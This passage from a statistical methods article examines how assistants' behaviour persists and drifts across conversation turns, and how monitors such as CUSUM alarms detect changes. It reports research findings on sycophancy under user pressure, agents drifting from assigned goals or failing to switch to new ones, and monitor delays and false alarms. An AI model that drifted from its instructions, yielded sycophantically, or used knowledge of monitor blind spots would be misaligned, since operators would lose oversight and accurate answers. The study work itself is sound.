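With zero inertia, a is L × r. At L = 0.65 and r = 0.55, the numerator is 0.132 and the denominator is 1.285, so the share is 0.10, which matches what Lu and colleagues found. When one message about therapy follows another, we can use the second to estimate where the model is, but it helps little in estimating whether the model has just moved.

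Unfortunately, substantial inertia fits the same percentages. If inertia is φ and users don't react to the replies, a is φ + r(1 − φr)L. Somewhat more persistent messages then make up for the inertia:

| Inertia, φ | Correlation of successive messages | Correlation of successive positions | Variance in position explained | Variance in change explained | Reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 65% | 10% | 0.81 |
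| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 65% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 65% | 10% | 0.50 |

The last column gives reactivity, β, in standard deviations of position per standard deviation of the message. A regression of position on the message alone would estimate 0.81 in every row, which is about 60% too high in the last one. This regression attributes the effects of earlier, similar messages to the current message. In the earlier example with random hostility and short conversations, leaving out the previous state made the estimate of reactivity too low, so the direction of the error depends on how persistent the inputs are.

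Predicting position from both the current message and the previous position would separate these three cases, provided the embedding captures what matters about the message. If the embedding misses the user's sarcasm, and sarcastic users stay sarcastic, the model will still attribute the sarcasm's effect to the previous position.

### Refusals after refusals

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of persistence in yes-or-no behaviour. They gave three open-weight models series of questions that tempt them to hallucinate (here, to answer incorrectly), to refuse or to be sycophantic. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and test set. A program labelled each reply by matching phrases such as "I cannot", and a manual check of 900 labels found about 6.5% of them wrong.

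The researchers estimated the probability that a model repeats the behaviour after showing it and the probability that it stays free of the behaviour after a reply without it. The sum of the two is the trace of the transition matrix. On SORRY-Bench, one of the refusal sets, these probabilities averaged 0.90 and 0.67, for a trace of 1.57. The models therefore refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after answering. The difference, 0.57, equals the trace minus 1. For a two-state chain in its long-run pattern, it is also the correlation between one turn and the next, so it can be compared with the autocorrelations in earlier sections. The trace was 1.59 on the other refusal set and only 1.12 to 1.13 for hallucination.

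However, Simhi and colleagues had ordered the questions by similarity to keep each conversation on one topic. The imaginary assistant whose user asked about explosives and then garden chemicals has a trace of 1.64, even though it has no carryover. When the researchers shuffled the questions, most of the correlation disappeared.

However, shuffling both breaks up the runs of similar requests and puts unrelated subjects next to each other, which could weaken a real effect of the previous reply. Simhi and colleagues favour the second explanation and say that carryover depends on a coherent topic. Another of their tests is more informative because it compares replies to the same question after different previous states. The table shows the trace minus 1 in all three tests.

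| Behaviour and test set | Similar questions in order | Shuffled questions | Same question after different states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
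| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The last column is calculated from the probabilities in the fixed-question test, whose row labels appear to be swapped. For Natural Questions, the main results give 0.74 for repeating a hallucination and 0.38 for staying free of one, while the fixed-question results give 0.29 and 0.74. Swapping the labels would make the two tests consistent on all six sets, and it would not change the sum of the two probabilities.

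Some dependence on the previous state therefore remains, averaging 0.10 compared with 0.31 in the main results. These two averages can't be used to calculate what share of the original persistence is carryover, because the main results average three models and draw on up to 5,000 questions per set, while the fixed-question test used only Llama 3.1 8B and 200 source questions. The test also kept only the questions for which the last step showed the behaviour at least once and lacked it at least once. The preceding question also differs between the two cases, and its wording could affect the next reply directly. The test does show that the similarity of neighbouring questions probably explains much of the refusal result and less of the sycophancy result.

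Simhi and colleagues also found that states two and three turns back help predict the next reply, though much less than the latest state does. This could reflect a longer memory in the model, but a topic that lasts several turns would produce the same pattern.

### Changing the history

An experiment avoids these difficulties by varying the history while keeping the current message fixed. Lu and colleagues combined 275 role instructions with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges with Qwen 3 32B and other models, then followed each exchange with the same 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Differences between the requests can't explain this, because every history was followed by all of them. But the role instruction was still in the context at the second turn,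 so the instruction, rather than the model's first reply, may have caused the effect.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) separates wrong answers that come from the user from those that come from the assistant. In one condition the user suggests a wrong answer, and in the other the assistant's own earlier turns contain it and the user asks the question again. Across both conditions, wrong answers lowered the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. When the context contains the assistant's wrong answer five times, it also contains the user's repeated requests without any objection, which the model could reasonably treat as a sign that the answer was acceptable.

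Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, asks whether such effects go away when the user takes the claim back. A simulated user pushes the same wrong answer more and more insistently over several turns, then tells the model to ignore all that and answer factually. Shnaidman takes the probability of the wrong answer after this reset and subtracts its probability in a clean conversation. Across seven open-weight models and two sets of 500 questions, this difference averaged 0.303, compared with −0.007 after neutral conversations of similar length.

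For the five combinations of model and question set with large gaps, Shnaidman then removed the pressure a piece at a time:

| What stays in the context before the reset | Average gap |
|---|---|
| All the pressure | 0.462 |
| All but the strongest turn | 0.408 |
| Only the weak pressure | 0.278 |
| No pressure | 0.001 |

The gap closed only when no pressure remained in the history. Wording the reset more strongly hardly helped. By a strict standard, an ordinary reset restored clean behaviour in only 2 of the 14 combinations of model and question set, and a retraction and an operator instruction each restored 2 as well. Replacing the history with a neutral summary restored 11, and deleting it restored all 14. Compaction could therefore sharply reduce carryover or preserve it, depending on whether the summary repeats the false claim.

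This is strong evidence that history matters when the current message is the same. It is weaker evidence of carryover, meaning an effect of the AI's earlier conduct, because the pressure turns contain both the user's claims and the AI's answers to them, as Shnaidman also points out. A dynamic model should treat any influence of the user's old messages as a lasting effect of past input, and any influence of the AI's old answers as carryover. Good current input can outweigh both effects. When Shnaidman kept the whole history but added trusted evidence about the answer, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%.

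*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) changes only the model's own words. In one experiment, a model kept a running counter, and the researchers altered a single line of its history so that the counter was 10 too high from step 100. The error was still there at step 200 in all 20 runs. When each later message included a reminder of the true value, all 20 runs returned to it, usually after one step. In the basic equation, inertia was 1 without the reminder and close to 0 with it. But adding to the last recorded value is the correct way to keep a counter, so the experiment shows that a model uses what it wrote earlier. A disposition such as candour may not persist in the same way.

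### When the files remember too

An agent's earlier actions also have lasting effects outside the conversation, in files, databases and bank balances. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026), agents managed a simulated fund with orders to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to reduce emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal over 30 steps, but the newer models hardly did. The newer models then took over one of GPT-4o-mini's failed runs for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

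The history came from another model, as in the main comparison by Ding and colleagues. Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories by reversing the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning enabled and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one.

The score in these simulations is essentially the share of the fund in the wrong stocks, so it depends on past decisions as well as current ones. Suppose an agent inherits $100 million in the wrong stocks, never sells any, and puts each new $10 million into the right ones. After ten correct purchases, its drift score is still 0.5. Something similar happened in a version where the goal was supposed to change partway through. Most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues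 count that as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. A developer interested in the agent's current disposition would do better to score each new decision.

The instructions also mattered. GPT-5-mini struggled to return to the goal with a weaker prompt that didn't explicitly cover existing holdings, but consistently returned to it with the stronger prompt. In a second simulation, where agents sort a queue of hospital patients, most models recovered fully after taking over. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because the task is simpler. It may also help that a queue is easier to correct than a portfolio.

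Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, vary the history and the outside world separately. They froze agents just after a database write in a simulated set of everyday apps. They then chose independently whether the history reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there, with these rates of completing the whole task:

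| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| History reports failure | 45% | 38% |
| History reports success | 28% | 49% |

A report of success lowers the completion rate by 17 points when it is false and raises it by 11 when it is true. Averaged over the two columns, these effects partly cancel, leaving a drop of only three points that understates how much the history matters. An experiment that varied the history over one fixed database would have found only one of these effects. Editing an agent's past replies without changing the files they describe therefore tests the effect of different conduct and the effect of a false record at the same time.

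Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, instead let the consequences of a flaw develop. They turned 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns and ran eight models on a clean version of each task and a version with one flaw, such as a false premise or altered data. When the flaw was an invalid citation, 74% of failures showed up only after at least two more turns, a delay that a model with a single lag would miss. Of the effects that lasted beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9% were still present at the final turn.

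Neither figure measures inertia, because later turns in these tasks use earlier results, so even an agent that starts each turn afresh would carry a wrong number forward. The tasks are also short, which limits the chances to recover. An agent with a 10% chance of recovering at each turn would recover from 19% of failures with two turns left and from 61% with nine turns left. Lyu and colleagues ran every version three times, and comparing the clean runs with each other would show how often two runs diverge without any flaw.

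### Crossing past conduct with current input

The developer who tracks candour can combine these ideas. The method is to fork each conversation at turn 10, swap one reply and vary the next message:

1. Write 40 scripts of ten user messages each, run each script once, and stop before the reply to message 10.
2. Draw 20 replies to message 10 and keep one of the most candid and one of the least candid, so that both are in the assistant's own voice.
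3. Follow each of them with a neutral message and, in another copy, with the same request in a hostile tone (3 on the scale from 0 to 10).
4. Draw eight replies to each of the four combinations and have the judges score them.

Suppose the two selected replies differ by 20 points on average and the next replies have these average scores:

| Previous reply | Neutral message | Hostile message |
|---|---|---|
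| Candid | 82 | 70 |
| Evasive | 74 | 56 |

With a neutral message, 8 points of the 20-point difference remain, so one-step carryover is 0.4. With a hostile message, 14 points remain, so carryover is 0.7. Reactivity is −12/3, or −4 points per unit of hostility, after a candid reply and −6 after an evasive one. A model with a single φ and a single β can't reproduce this table without an extra term for the product of the previous state and the current input.

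The plan takes 800 calls to find the replies to swap and 1,280 to produce the replies to analyze. If the scores of repeated replies have a standard deviation of 12 and the true effects vary between scripts with a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is about 1.4 for the average effect of the previous reply (11 points here) and about 1.8 for the difference between the two carryover effects (6 points). A different judge should measure the 20-point gap between the selected replies, because the first judge's errors influenced which replies were selected and so make the gap look too large.

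The two replies may also differ in length or warmth, and either difference could affect the next reply. Choosing pairs of similar length helps, and so does repeating the experiment with pairs that differ in length but not in candour.

By changing other parts of the conversation, the developer can separate effects that an ordinary series mixes together:

| What differs between the copies | What stays the same | What the next reply reveals |
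|---|---|---|
| Current user message | All earlier text | Reactivity |
| Latest reply | All user messages and earlier replies | One-step carryover |
| Reply at turn 5 | All user messages, and the replies at turns 6 to 10 | Direct effect of an old reply |
| Reply at turn 5, with fresh replies at turns 6 to 10 | All user messages | Total effect of an old reply |
| User message at turn 5 | All replies and later user messages | Direct effect of an old input |
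| Files or database | The whole conversation | Effect of the environment |

The third row tests the assumption that the past matters only through the present state. If that were true, changing turn 5 would have no effect once the replies at turns 6 to 10 were the same in both copies. The comparison is a little artificial because the replayed replies may not fit the changed reply, and the model may react to the mismatch.

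If a developer swaps in replies that lack a model's usual format, the model may change its format too, and the developer could mistake that change for carryover of a disposition. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines how errors in a model's history lead to more errors, and describes the difficulty of inserting errors into histories that should also contain written reasoning. When the earlier turns contained no reasoning, Gemma 3 models stopped reasoning, even when explicitly told to do it. Using replies drawn from the same model under the same settings avoids this problem.

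The source of a statement may also matter. In another experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, an agent had saved a wrong value. The next agent got 51% of the remaining items right when the user's turn included a neutral note, and 66% when the note gave the correct value. When the researchers instead rewrote the agent's own action as if it had saved the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The two edits differ in truth and position as well as in speaker, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the reversal.

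### Users who respond to the assistant

So far, the user's messages have come from a script. Real users respond to what the assistant writes, so their next message depends partly on the assistant's earlier conduct. If an evasive reply makes the user angrier, and anger makes the assistant more evasive, the two form a feedback loop.

Let x(t) be the hostility of the message relative to its usual level, and suppose it depends on the assistant's previous state:

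x(t) = κη(t−1) + u(t)

Here κ measures how the user responds to the assistant, and u(t) is everything else that affects the user's tone. Putting this into the equation for the state gives

η(t) = (φ + βκ)η(t−1) + βu(t) + ζ(t)

Suppose φ is 0.3, β is −4, and the user's next message is one point more hostile for every 10 points of candour lost, so κ is −0.1. Then βκ is 0.4, and deviations persist as if inertia were φ + βκ = 0.7. One turn after a 20-point drop, candour is 14 points below its usual level with this user, compared with 6 points below with a scripted user. If the user becomes half a point less hostile for every 10 points lost, φ + βκ is only 0.1. If the user becomes 1.75 points more hostile, φ + βκ reaches 1, and the assistant no longer tends to return to its usual level.

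An analysis that includes hostility as an input estimates the value of 0.3, which describes the assistant with the input held fixed and is therefore fairer for comparing two models. Leaving hostility out gives 0.7, which describes conversations with these users and is a better guide to what happens after release. Even with hostility included, the estimate of φ will contain part of the loop if users show their annoyance in ways the rating misses, such as by leaving out useful details.

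Some of the experiments above contain such loops. In the fund simulation, an agent that starts to drift receives messages praising its new direction. A newer model that takes over the run therefore reads both the older model's trades and the praise for them. In *The Assistant Axis*, the simulated users wrote each message in response to the conversation so far, so a strong effect of the latest message doesn't rule out an indirect effect of earlier replies. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a study by Xiao and colleagues that addresses this path directly by independently varying what a model remembers and the next question, which a wrong answer may have shaped.

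The developer can measure the user's side of the loop with the same pairs of replies. A simulated user responds once to the candid reply at turn 10 and once to the evasive one, and a judge rates the hostility of each response without seeing the reply that preceded it. If the evasive replies are 20 points less candid and the responses to them are 2 points more hostile, κ is −0.1. Simulated users may be more or less patient than real ones, so the developer may want to check the result with real users. A real user can't answer the same turn twice without remembering the first time, so the developer has to randomly assign the two kinds of reply to different people, which takes more conversations.

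## Estimating drift, equilibrium and sudden change

Suppose an assistant's candour falls from 80 at turn 1 to 71 at turn 40, even after a developer has allowed for the effects of the user's messages. The assistant's usual level of candour may be falling a little every turn, it may have dropped once, or there may be no usual level to return to. Each possibility gives a different forecast for turn 80.

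### Five processes that can look alike

| Process | Equation | Forecast for turn 80 | What tells it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | y(t) = α + st + e(t) | 62 | Over repeated runs, the average moves along a line and the spread between runs stays the same |
| Random walk | y(t) = y(t−1) + ζ(t) | 71, with a wide margin | Over repeated runs, the average stays put and the spread keeps growing |
| Return to a fixed level | y(t) = μ + φ(y(t−1) − μ) + ζ(t) | 80 | A deviation shrinks by the same share every turn |
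| Switch between levels | y(t) = μ₁ + e(t) or μ₂ + e(t) | 71, or 80 after a switch back | Scores cluster around two values |
| Independent variation | y(t) = μ + e(t) | 80 | The last score doesn't help to predict the next |

Here s is the slope of the trend, e(t) is variation that affects only one score, and ζ(t) is the innovation. The equation for return to a fixed level becomes a random walk at φ = 1 and independent variation at φ = 0.

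A random walk can easily look like a trend. If candour takes a random step with a standard deviation of 1.5 points each turn, then after 36 turns about a third of conversations will be at least 9 points from where they started. MATILDA's *Deterministic versus stochastic trends*, a guide from Utrecht University, points out that autocorrelations don't help tell the two apart, because they are large and fade slowly in both cases.

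Repeated runs help distinguish a trend from a random walk. If 40 conversations were all random walks of this kind, their average change after 36 turns would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so an average fall of 9 points would indicate a trend. To distinguish a random walk from a slow return, the developer can repeat the carryover experiment with swapped replies and measure after ten turns. An inertia of 0.8 would leave 11% of the initial difference, while a random walk would leave all of it.

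Psychologists usually have only one run per person and have to choose between models by how well each fits the data. Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into in‐sample and out‐of‐sample model selection*, reviewed 120 studies of individual time series and found that half hadn't properly checked whether the level and dynamics stayed constant. In their simulations, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) was the best method overall for picking the true process. BIC penalises every extra parameter, so with 40 scores, a parameter is worth adding only if it makes the data at least about 6.3 times as probable. Zhang and colleagues still advise researchers to consider what they know about the process as well as the fit.

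### Modelling a trend apart from inertia

Leaving out a trend makes inertia look too high, because early scores are mostly above the overall average and late ones mostly below it. Suppose candour falls steadily from 80 to 71 over 40 turns, and scores vary independently around that line with a standard deviation of 4. Neighbouring scores then correlate at about 0.3, although inertia is zero.

Residual DSEM deals with this by giving the trend its own equation and applying inertia only to deviations from the trend:

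y(i,t) = α(i) + s(i)t + η(i,t)

η(i,t) = φ(i)η(i,t−1) + ζ(i,t)

Suppose α is 80, s is −0.25 and φ is 0.5. The usual level at turn 20 is 75, so a score of 65 is a deviation of −10. At turn 21, the usual level is 74.75 and half of the deviation remains, so the model predicts a score of 69.75. The slope s(i) can vary between conversations, so the developer can estimate the average drift and how much drift varies between conversations. *Workers’ emotional exhaustion and mental well-being over the COVID-19 pandemic* uses the same two equations to test whether exhaustion rose over time and whether the rise differed between workers.

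A common alternative adds time directly to the autoregressive equation:

y(t) = α + ct + φy(t−1) + ζ(t)

The long-run slope of the trend is c/(1 − φ) rather than c, because part of the earlier decline also carries over into each turn. In the example, c would be −0.125, so a developer who read c as the drift per turn would report only half the true amount.

*Continuous Time Dynamic Structural Equation Models* (Asparouhov and Muthén, 2024) explains that predictors in residual DSEM affect only the score at the same moment. That suits a trend but not a hostile message whose effect lasts several turns. A state-space model can put time in the first equation, which describes the observed score, and hostility in the second, which describes how the latent state changes from turn to turn. The meaning of "drift" also varies in this literature. Asparouhov and Muthén's "drift parameter" is the logarithm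 of the autocorrelation over one unit of time, which measures how fast deviations die out, while in MATILDA drift is the constant added at each step of a random walk.

Modeling a trend with the wrong shape can distort estimates as much as leaving the trend out. Sørensen and McCormick (2025), in *Modeling Cycles, Trends and Time-Varying Effects in Dynamic Structural Equation Models*, simulated 50 people with 200 time points each, an average inertia of 0.6 and a strongly curved trend. A model with a straight trend estimated the average inertia as 1.00, which would make every series look like a random walk. It also missed the differences in inertia between people.

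Sørensen and McCormick solve this with a spline, a flexible curve built from simple pieces, and a prior that favours straight lines unless the data support a bend. With enough pieces, the estimate of inertia came down to 0.67. When the true trend was straight, the flexible model estimated 0.60, so the extra flexibility did almost no harm. A 40-turn conversation is a harder case than a series of 200 points, because a flexible curve could follow a slow deviation and make inertia look too low. A safer model estimates one curve for all conversations and lets each differ from it only by a straight line.

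Repeating patterns need similar treatment. Sørensen and McCormick also analysed 60 days of drinking reports from 93 people, who drank most on Fridays and Saturdays. After allowing for the day of the week and a slight downward trend, they estimated an average inertia of only 0.06. A coding agent that cycles through planning, editing and testing may well be more cautious in some phases than in others.

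### The restoring force in *Drift No More?*

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in conversations settles at an equilibrium instead of growing without limit. They measure drift as D(t), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the tested model and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. D(t) is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

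In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to produce exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user pushed increasingly hard for a conversational style and personal anecdotes. Another task used τ-bench, a benchmark of conversations with shop and airline agents, and models played customers with a fixed goal. Some runs included reminders of the original instructions or goal.

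To test for an equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues regressed each change in divergence on its current value:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + error

They read a negative b as a restoring force that pulls divergence back towards −a/b. But adding D(t) to both sides turns their equation into the basic autoregressive equation, with φ = 1 + b. When b is −1, φ is zero and the current value has no influence on the next one.

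Such a slope isn't evidence of a force, because rolls of a die produce one too. After a six, the next roll averages 3.5, so the average change is −2.5. After a one, it is +2.5. The regression gives b = −1 and an "equilibrium" of 3.5, although nothing pulls the rolls toward it. R² is 0.5 because the current roll explains half the variance of the change and the next roll explains the other half.

| Model and condition | b | φ = 1 + b | R² | Estimated equilibrium |
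|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, in theory | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | The average |
| GPT-4.1, no reminders | −0.957 | 0.043 | 0.494 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.250 | −0.250 | 0.626 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no reminders | −1.049 | −0.049 | 0.494 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reminders | −1.007 | −0.007 | 0.278 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reminders | −1.432 | −0.432 | 0.723 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminders | −2.444 | −1.444 | 0.538 | 17.6 |

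Without reminders, GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B look almost exactly like the die. A high R² doesn't support the argument either. For a long, stable series, R² equals (1 − φ)/2, where φ is the inertia, so a disposition that returns slowly to its level, with an inertia of 0.8, would have an R² of only 0.1.

The regressions also seem to rest on very little data. Dongre and colleagues report six rank correlations between D(t) and the next change, and all six are values that a rank correlation can take with exactly seven data points. Eight turns give seven changes, so each regression probably used a single series, perhaps the average over conversations. Averaging would remove most of the differences between conversations and leave mainly the effect of the instruction they all received at a given turn. Dongre and colleagues describe the correlations as below −0.7, but two of them are −0.321 and −0.536.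 If the values of D(t) were independent draws, the correlation would be about −0.7.

With seven points, φ has a standard error of almost 0.4, and the short-series bias pulls the estimate down. The data therefore can't show a restoring force or rule out an inertia of 0.5. They also can't rule out a random walk with noisy scores. If the true divergence took random steps with a standard deviation of 1 and each score had an error of 5, the slope over eight turns would also be close to −1.

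The results with reminders fit the theory worse. For Llama 8B, φ is −1.444, which is outside the stable range of −1 to 1. Under the paper's equation, a deviation of 1 would become −1.4, then 2.1, then −3.0, and the swings would keep growing. More likely, the estimate is off because the reminders came only at certain turns, while the regression assumes the same a and b throughout. For Llama 70B, the estimated equilibrium rises from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the text describes a consistent fall.

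The proof assumes that deviations shrink by a constant factor, so it doesn't show that an equilibrium exists. Its upper bound on the distance from equilibrium also becomes negative in long conversations if the reminders are stronger than the noise, even though a distance can't be negative. Dongre and colleagues call the result illustrative and don't claim that it holds for all models.

It remains true that divergence didn't visibly grow over eight turns, even as the conflicting instructions became stronger, but a moderate rise would be hard to see. The residuals for Llama 70B without reminders have a standard deviation of 4.3, so the slope of a line fitted to eight turns has a standard error of about 0.66 per turn. A rise from 15 to 20 over the conversation would be barely larger than its standard error.

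The evidence that reminders help also holds, at least in τ-bench. Reminders reduced average divergence by 6 to 12%, and a judge model's ratings of how well the simulated customers kept to their profile and goal rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. This shows that the models respond to reminders, but to show a restoring force, the researchers would have to push a conversation's divergence away from its usual level and measure whether it returns without a reminder.

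### Conversations that settle somewhere else

Longer conversations between models seem to move before they settle. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted each reply to an embedding, subtracted the average for its topic, and tracked the conversation through the resulting space. The newest models were from the Claude 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 families.

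Debates between copies of one model started in a region shared by all the models and then moved towards a region typical of that model. The same pattern appeared when both copies had neutral roles instead of arguing opposite sides. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like.

Their separation score is weaker evidence than these plots. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance between two groups always includes the spread within each group, so the score can't be below 1. Two models with identical scatters of endpoints would score 2. The reported scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, and half of the eight are below 2. When the score is below 2, the regions may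 overlap, or they may be separate and the nearest model's endpoints tightly packed.

If models do settle in this way, their scores start away from a fixed level and move towards it. Suppose an assistant's candour starts at 80, its usual level in long conversations is 71, and its inertia is 0.9. Its expected candour is 74.1 after ten turns, 72.1 after twenty and 71.1 after forty. A straight line fitted to the first ten turns would predict about 56 at turn 40.

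The level also depends on the other speaker. In debates between different models, Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence. A level measured between copies of one model may therefore be a poor guide to conversations with people. Ko and Geiping cite an extreme example that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

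### Agents that fail to switch

Agents can also drift by keeping to old behaviour after their instructions require something new. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini manage a simulated investment fund, with 20 random seeds per condition. One drift score is how much the share of the budget invested in stocks that suit the assigned goal falls under pressure. If an agent invests 80% in such stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

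In one experiment, the agent's goal was profit, but it received emails and news articles urging it to cut emissions. After 30 steps, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a simple system prompt. Instructing the agent in the prompt to pursue only its goal removed most of the drift.

In another experiment, agents had to pursue profit until the fund reached a target and then switch to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks more than it did in the baseline, and its only drift was that it sometimes failed to sell old holdings. It was tested in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking before the switch.

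In these runs, the agent should switch immediately between levels, and the drift score measures how far it falls short of doing so. Drift in this experiment is therefore closer to excessive inertia than to a trend. A chart of the runs could mislead the developer, because an agent whose investments never change would look stable.

Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, so distance from the system prompt can't explain much of it. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's actions with random text, drift increased with the number of these examples. This suggests that agents copy patterns in their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting that explanation were not statistically significant.

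The drift scores have a small upward bias because Arike and colleagues count any improvement over the baseline as zero. If chance alone made the difference from the baseline vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be 0.04 with no real drift. That is too small to affect the large scores, but it matters when a model hardly drifts.

Arike and colleagues advise against using their test of goal drift to compare later models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it. Most newer models also resisted pressure to drift from their goals in a similar simulation by Menon and colleagues. But a model's manner can drift too, and in ContextEcho even a model as recent as Opus 5 showed a large shift in manner.

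### Finding a sudden change

Researchers can look for a sudden change in a finished record by trying every possible position for it. *Inspecting Gradual and Abrupt Changes in Emotion Dynamics* does this with 1,474 reports from one patient with depression, who reduced their medication during a 239-day study. The method fits a model without a break, then one with a break at each point in turn. It accepts the best break only if it improves the fit by a wide margin, because with over a thousand positions to try, one will often look good by chance.

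The inertia of the patient's negative feelings rose gradually and then dropped suddenly at day 47, five days after the reduction began. The analysis also found a later break, at day 106 or about day 120 depending on the fit criterion. The inertia of positive feelings changed only gradually. Detecting even a pronounced break takes about 100 time points, so the method suits long agent runs better than 40-turn chats.

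A monitor has to detect changes while the run is still going on. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes a general rule for this, in which the developer computes a statistic W(t) from the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time it exceeds a threshold h. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

A classic statistic is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose the assistant's usual candour is 80, single scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the developer wants to detect a lasting fall to 71. The rule is

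W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + 80 − y(t) − 4.5)

Each score below 75.5 raises the total, and each score above it lowers the total, which can't fall below zero. The allowance of 4.5 is half the fall that the developer wants to detect. With a threshold of 50, a run might look like this:

| Turn | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 66 | 74 | 81 | 63 | 70 | 60 | 73 | 77 | 68 | 72 |
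| Total, W | 9.5 | 11 | 5.5 | 18 | 23.5 | 39 | 41.5 | 40 | 47.5 | 51 |

The alarm goes off at turn 40 because the scores taken together are very unusual for this assistant, even though the lowest is only two standard deviations below 80.

If the scores are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives one false alarm every 620 turns and an average delay of 11 turns after a real fall. Lowering the threshold to 40 shortens the delay to 9 turns but gives a false alarm every 240 turns.

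One false alarm in 620 turns is still a lot for a widely used assistant. A thousand conversations of 40 turns would produce 50 to 60 false alarms. If candour really fell in ten of those conversations, no more than about 15% of the alarms would be correct. It therefore makes sense to respond to a first alarm with a quick check, such as a few probes on forks.

### When scores depend on each other

The calculation above assumes independent scores, but inertia makes them correlated. Suppose the scores still have a standard deviation of 10, but the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.5 and halves with each further turn. Low scores now come in runs, and by a rough calculation the same rule gives a false alarm about every 50 turns. Raising the threshold until false alarms are as rare as before increases the average delay from 11 turns to about 26.

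The developer could instead apply the rule to the prediction errors of the fitted dynamic model, which are independent if the model is right. This restores the false alarm rate but doesn't shorten the delay. After the first low score, the model predicts another, so a lasting fall of 9 points produces prediction errors of only 4.5 on average. Inertia makes a passing deviation look more like a lasting change, so the monitor needs more turns to tell them apart. A delay of 26 steps is short relative to a coding run of several thousand steps, but it takes up most of a 40-turn chat.

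A single shock can also set off the alarm. If an angry message lowers candour by 20 points and nothing else varies, the total peaks at 21.5 with an inertia of 0.5. With an inertia of 0.8, it peaks at 47.5, just under the threshold. With an inertia of 0.95, the alarm goes off on the fourth turn, although the usual level hasn't changed.

Values from overlapping windows are dependent even when the scores are independent. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes an alarm when an index of 12 measures stays below 0.75 in three consecutive rolling windows of 50 interactions. If the window moves forward one interaction at a time, the three windows share 48 interactions, so requiring three low values is barely stricter than requiring one. Rath's estimates of how often agents drift come from a simulation, so they don't show how common drift is in real agents.

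The simplest way to set a threshold is to run the rule on stored conversations in which the developer is confident that nothing changed. With 1,000 such conversations, the developer can choose the threshold that only ten of them exceed. This accounts for inertia, skewed scores and the mix of topics without a formula, as long as future conversations resemble the stored ones. Xie cites researchers on multi-agent systems who question fixed baselines when agents learn or their inputs adapt. A baseline that updates itself avoids outdated comparisons, but if it updates too quickly, it will follow a slow decline and the rule will never raise an alarm.

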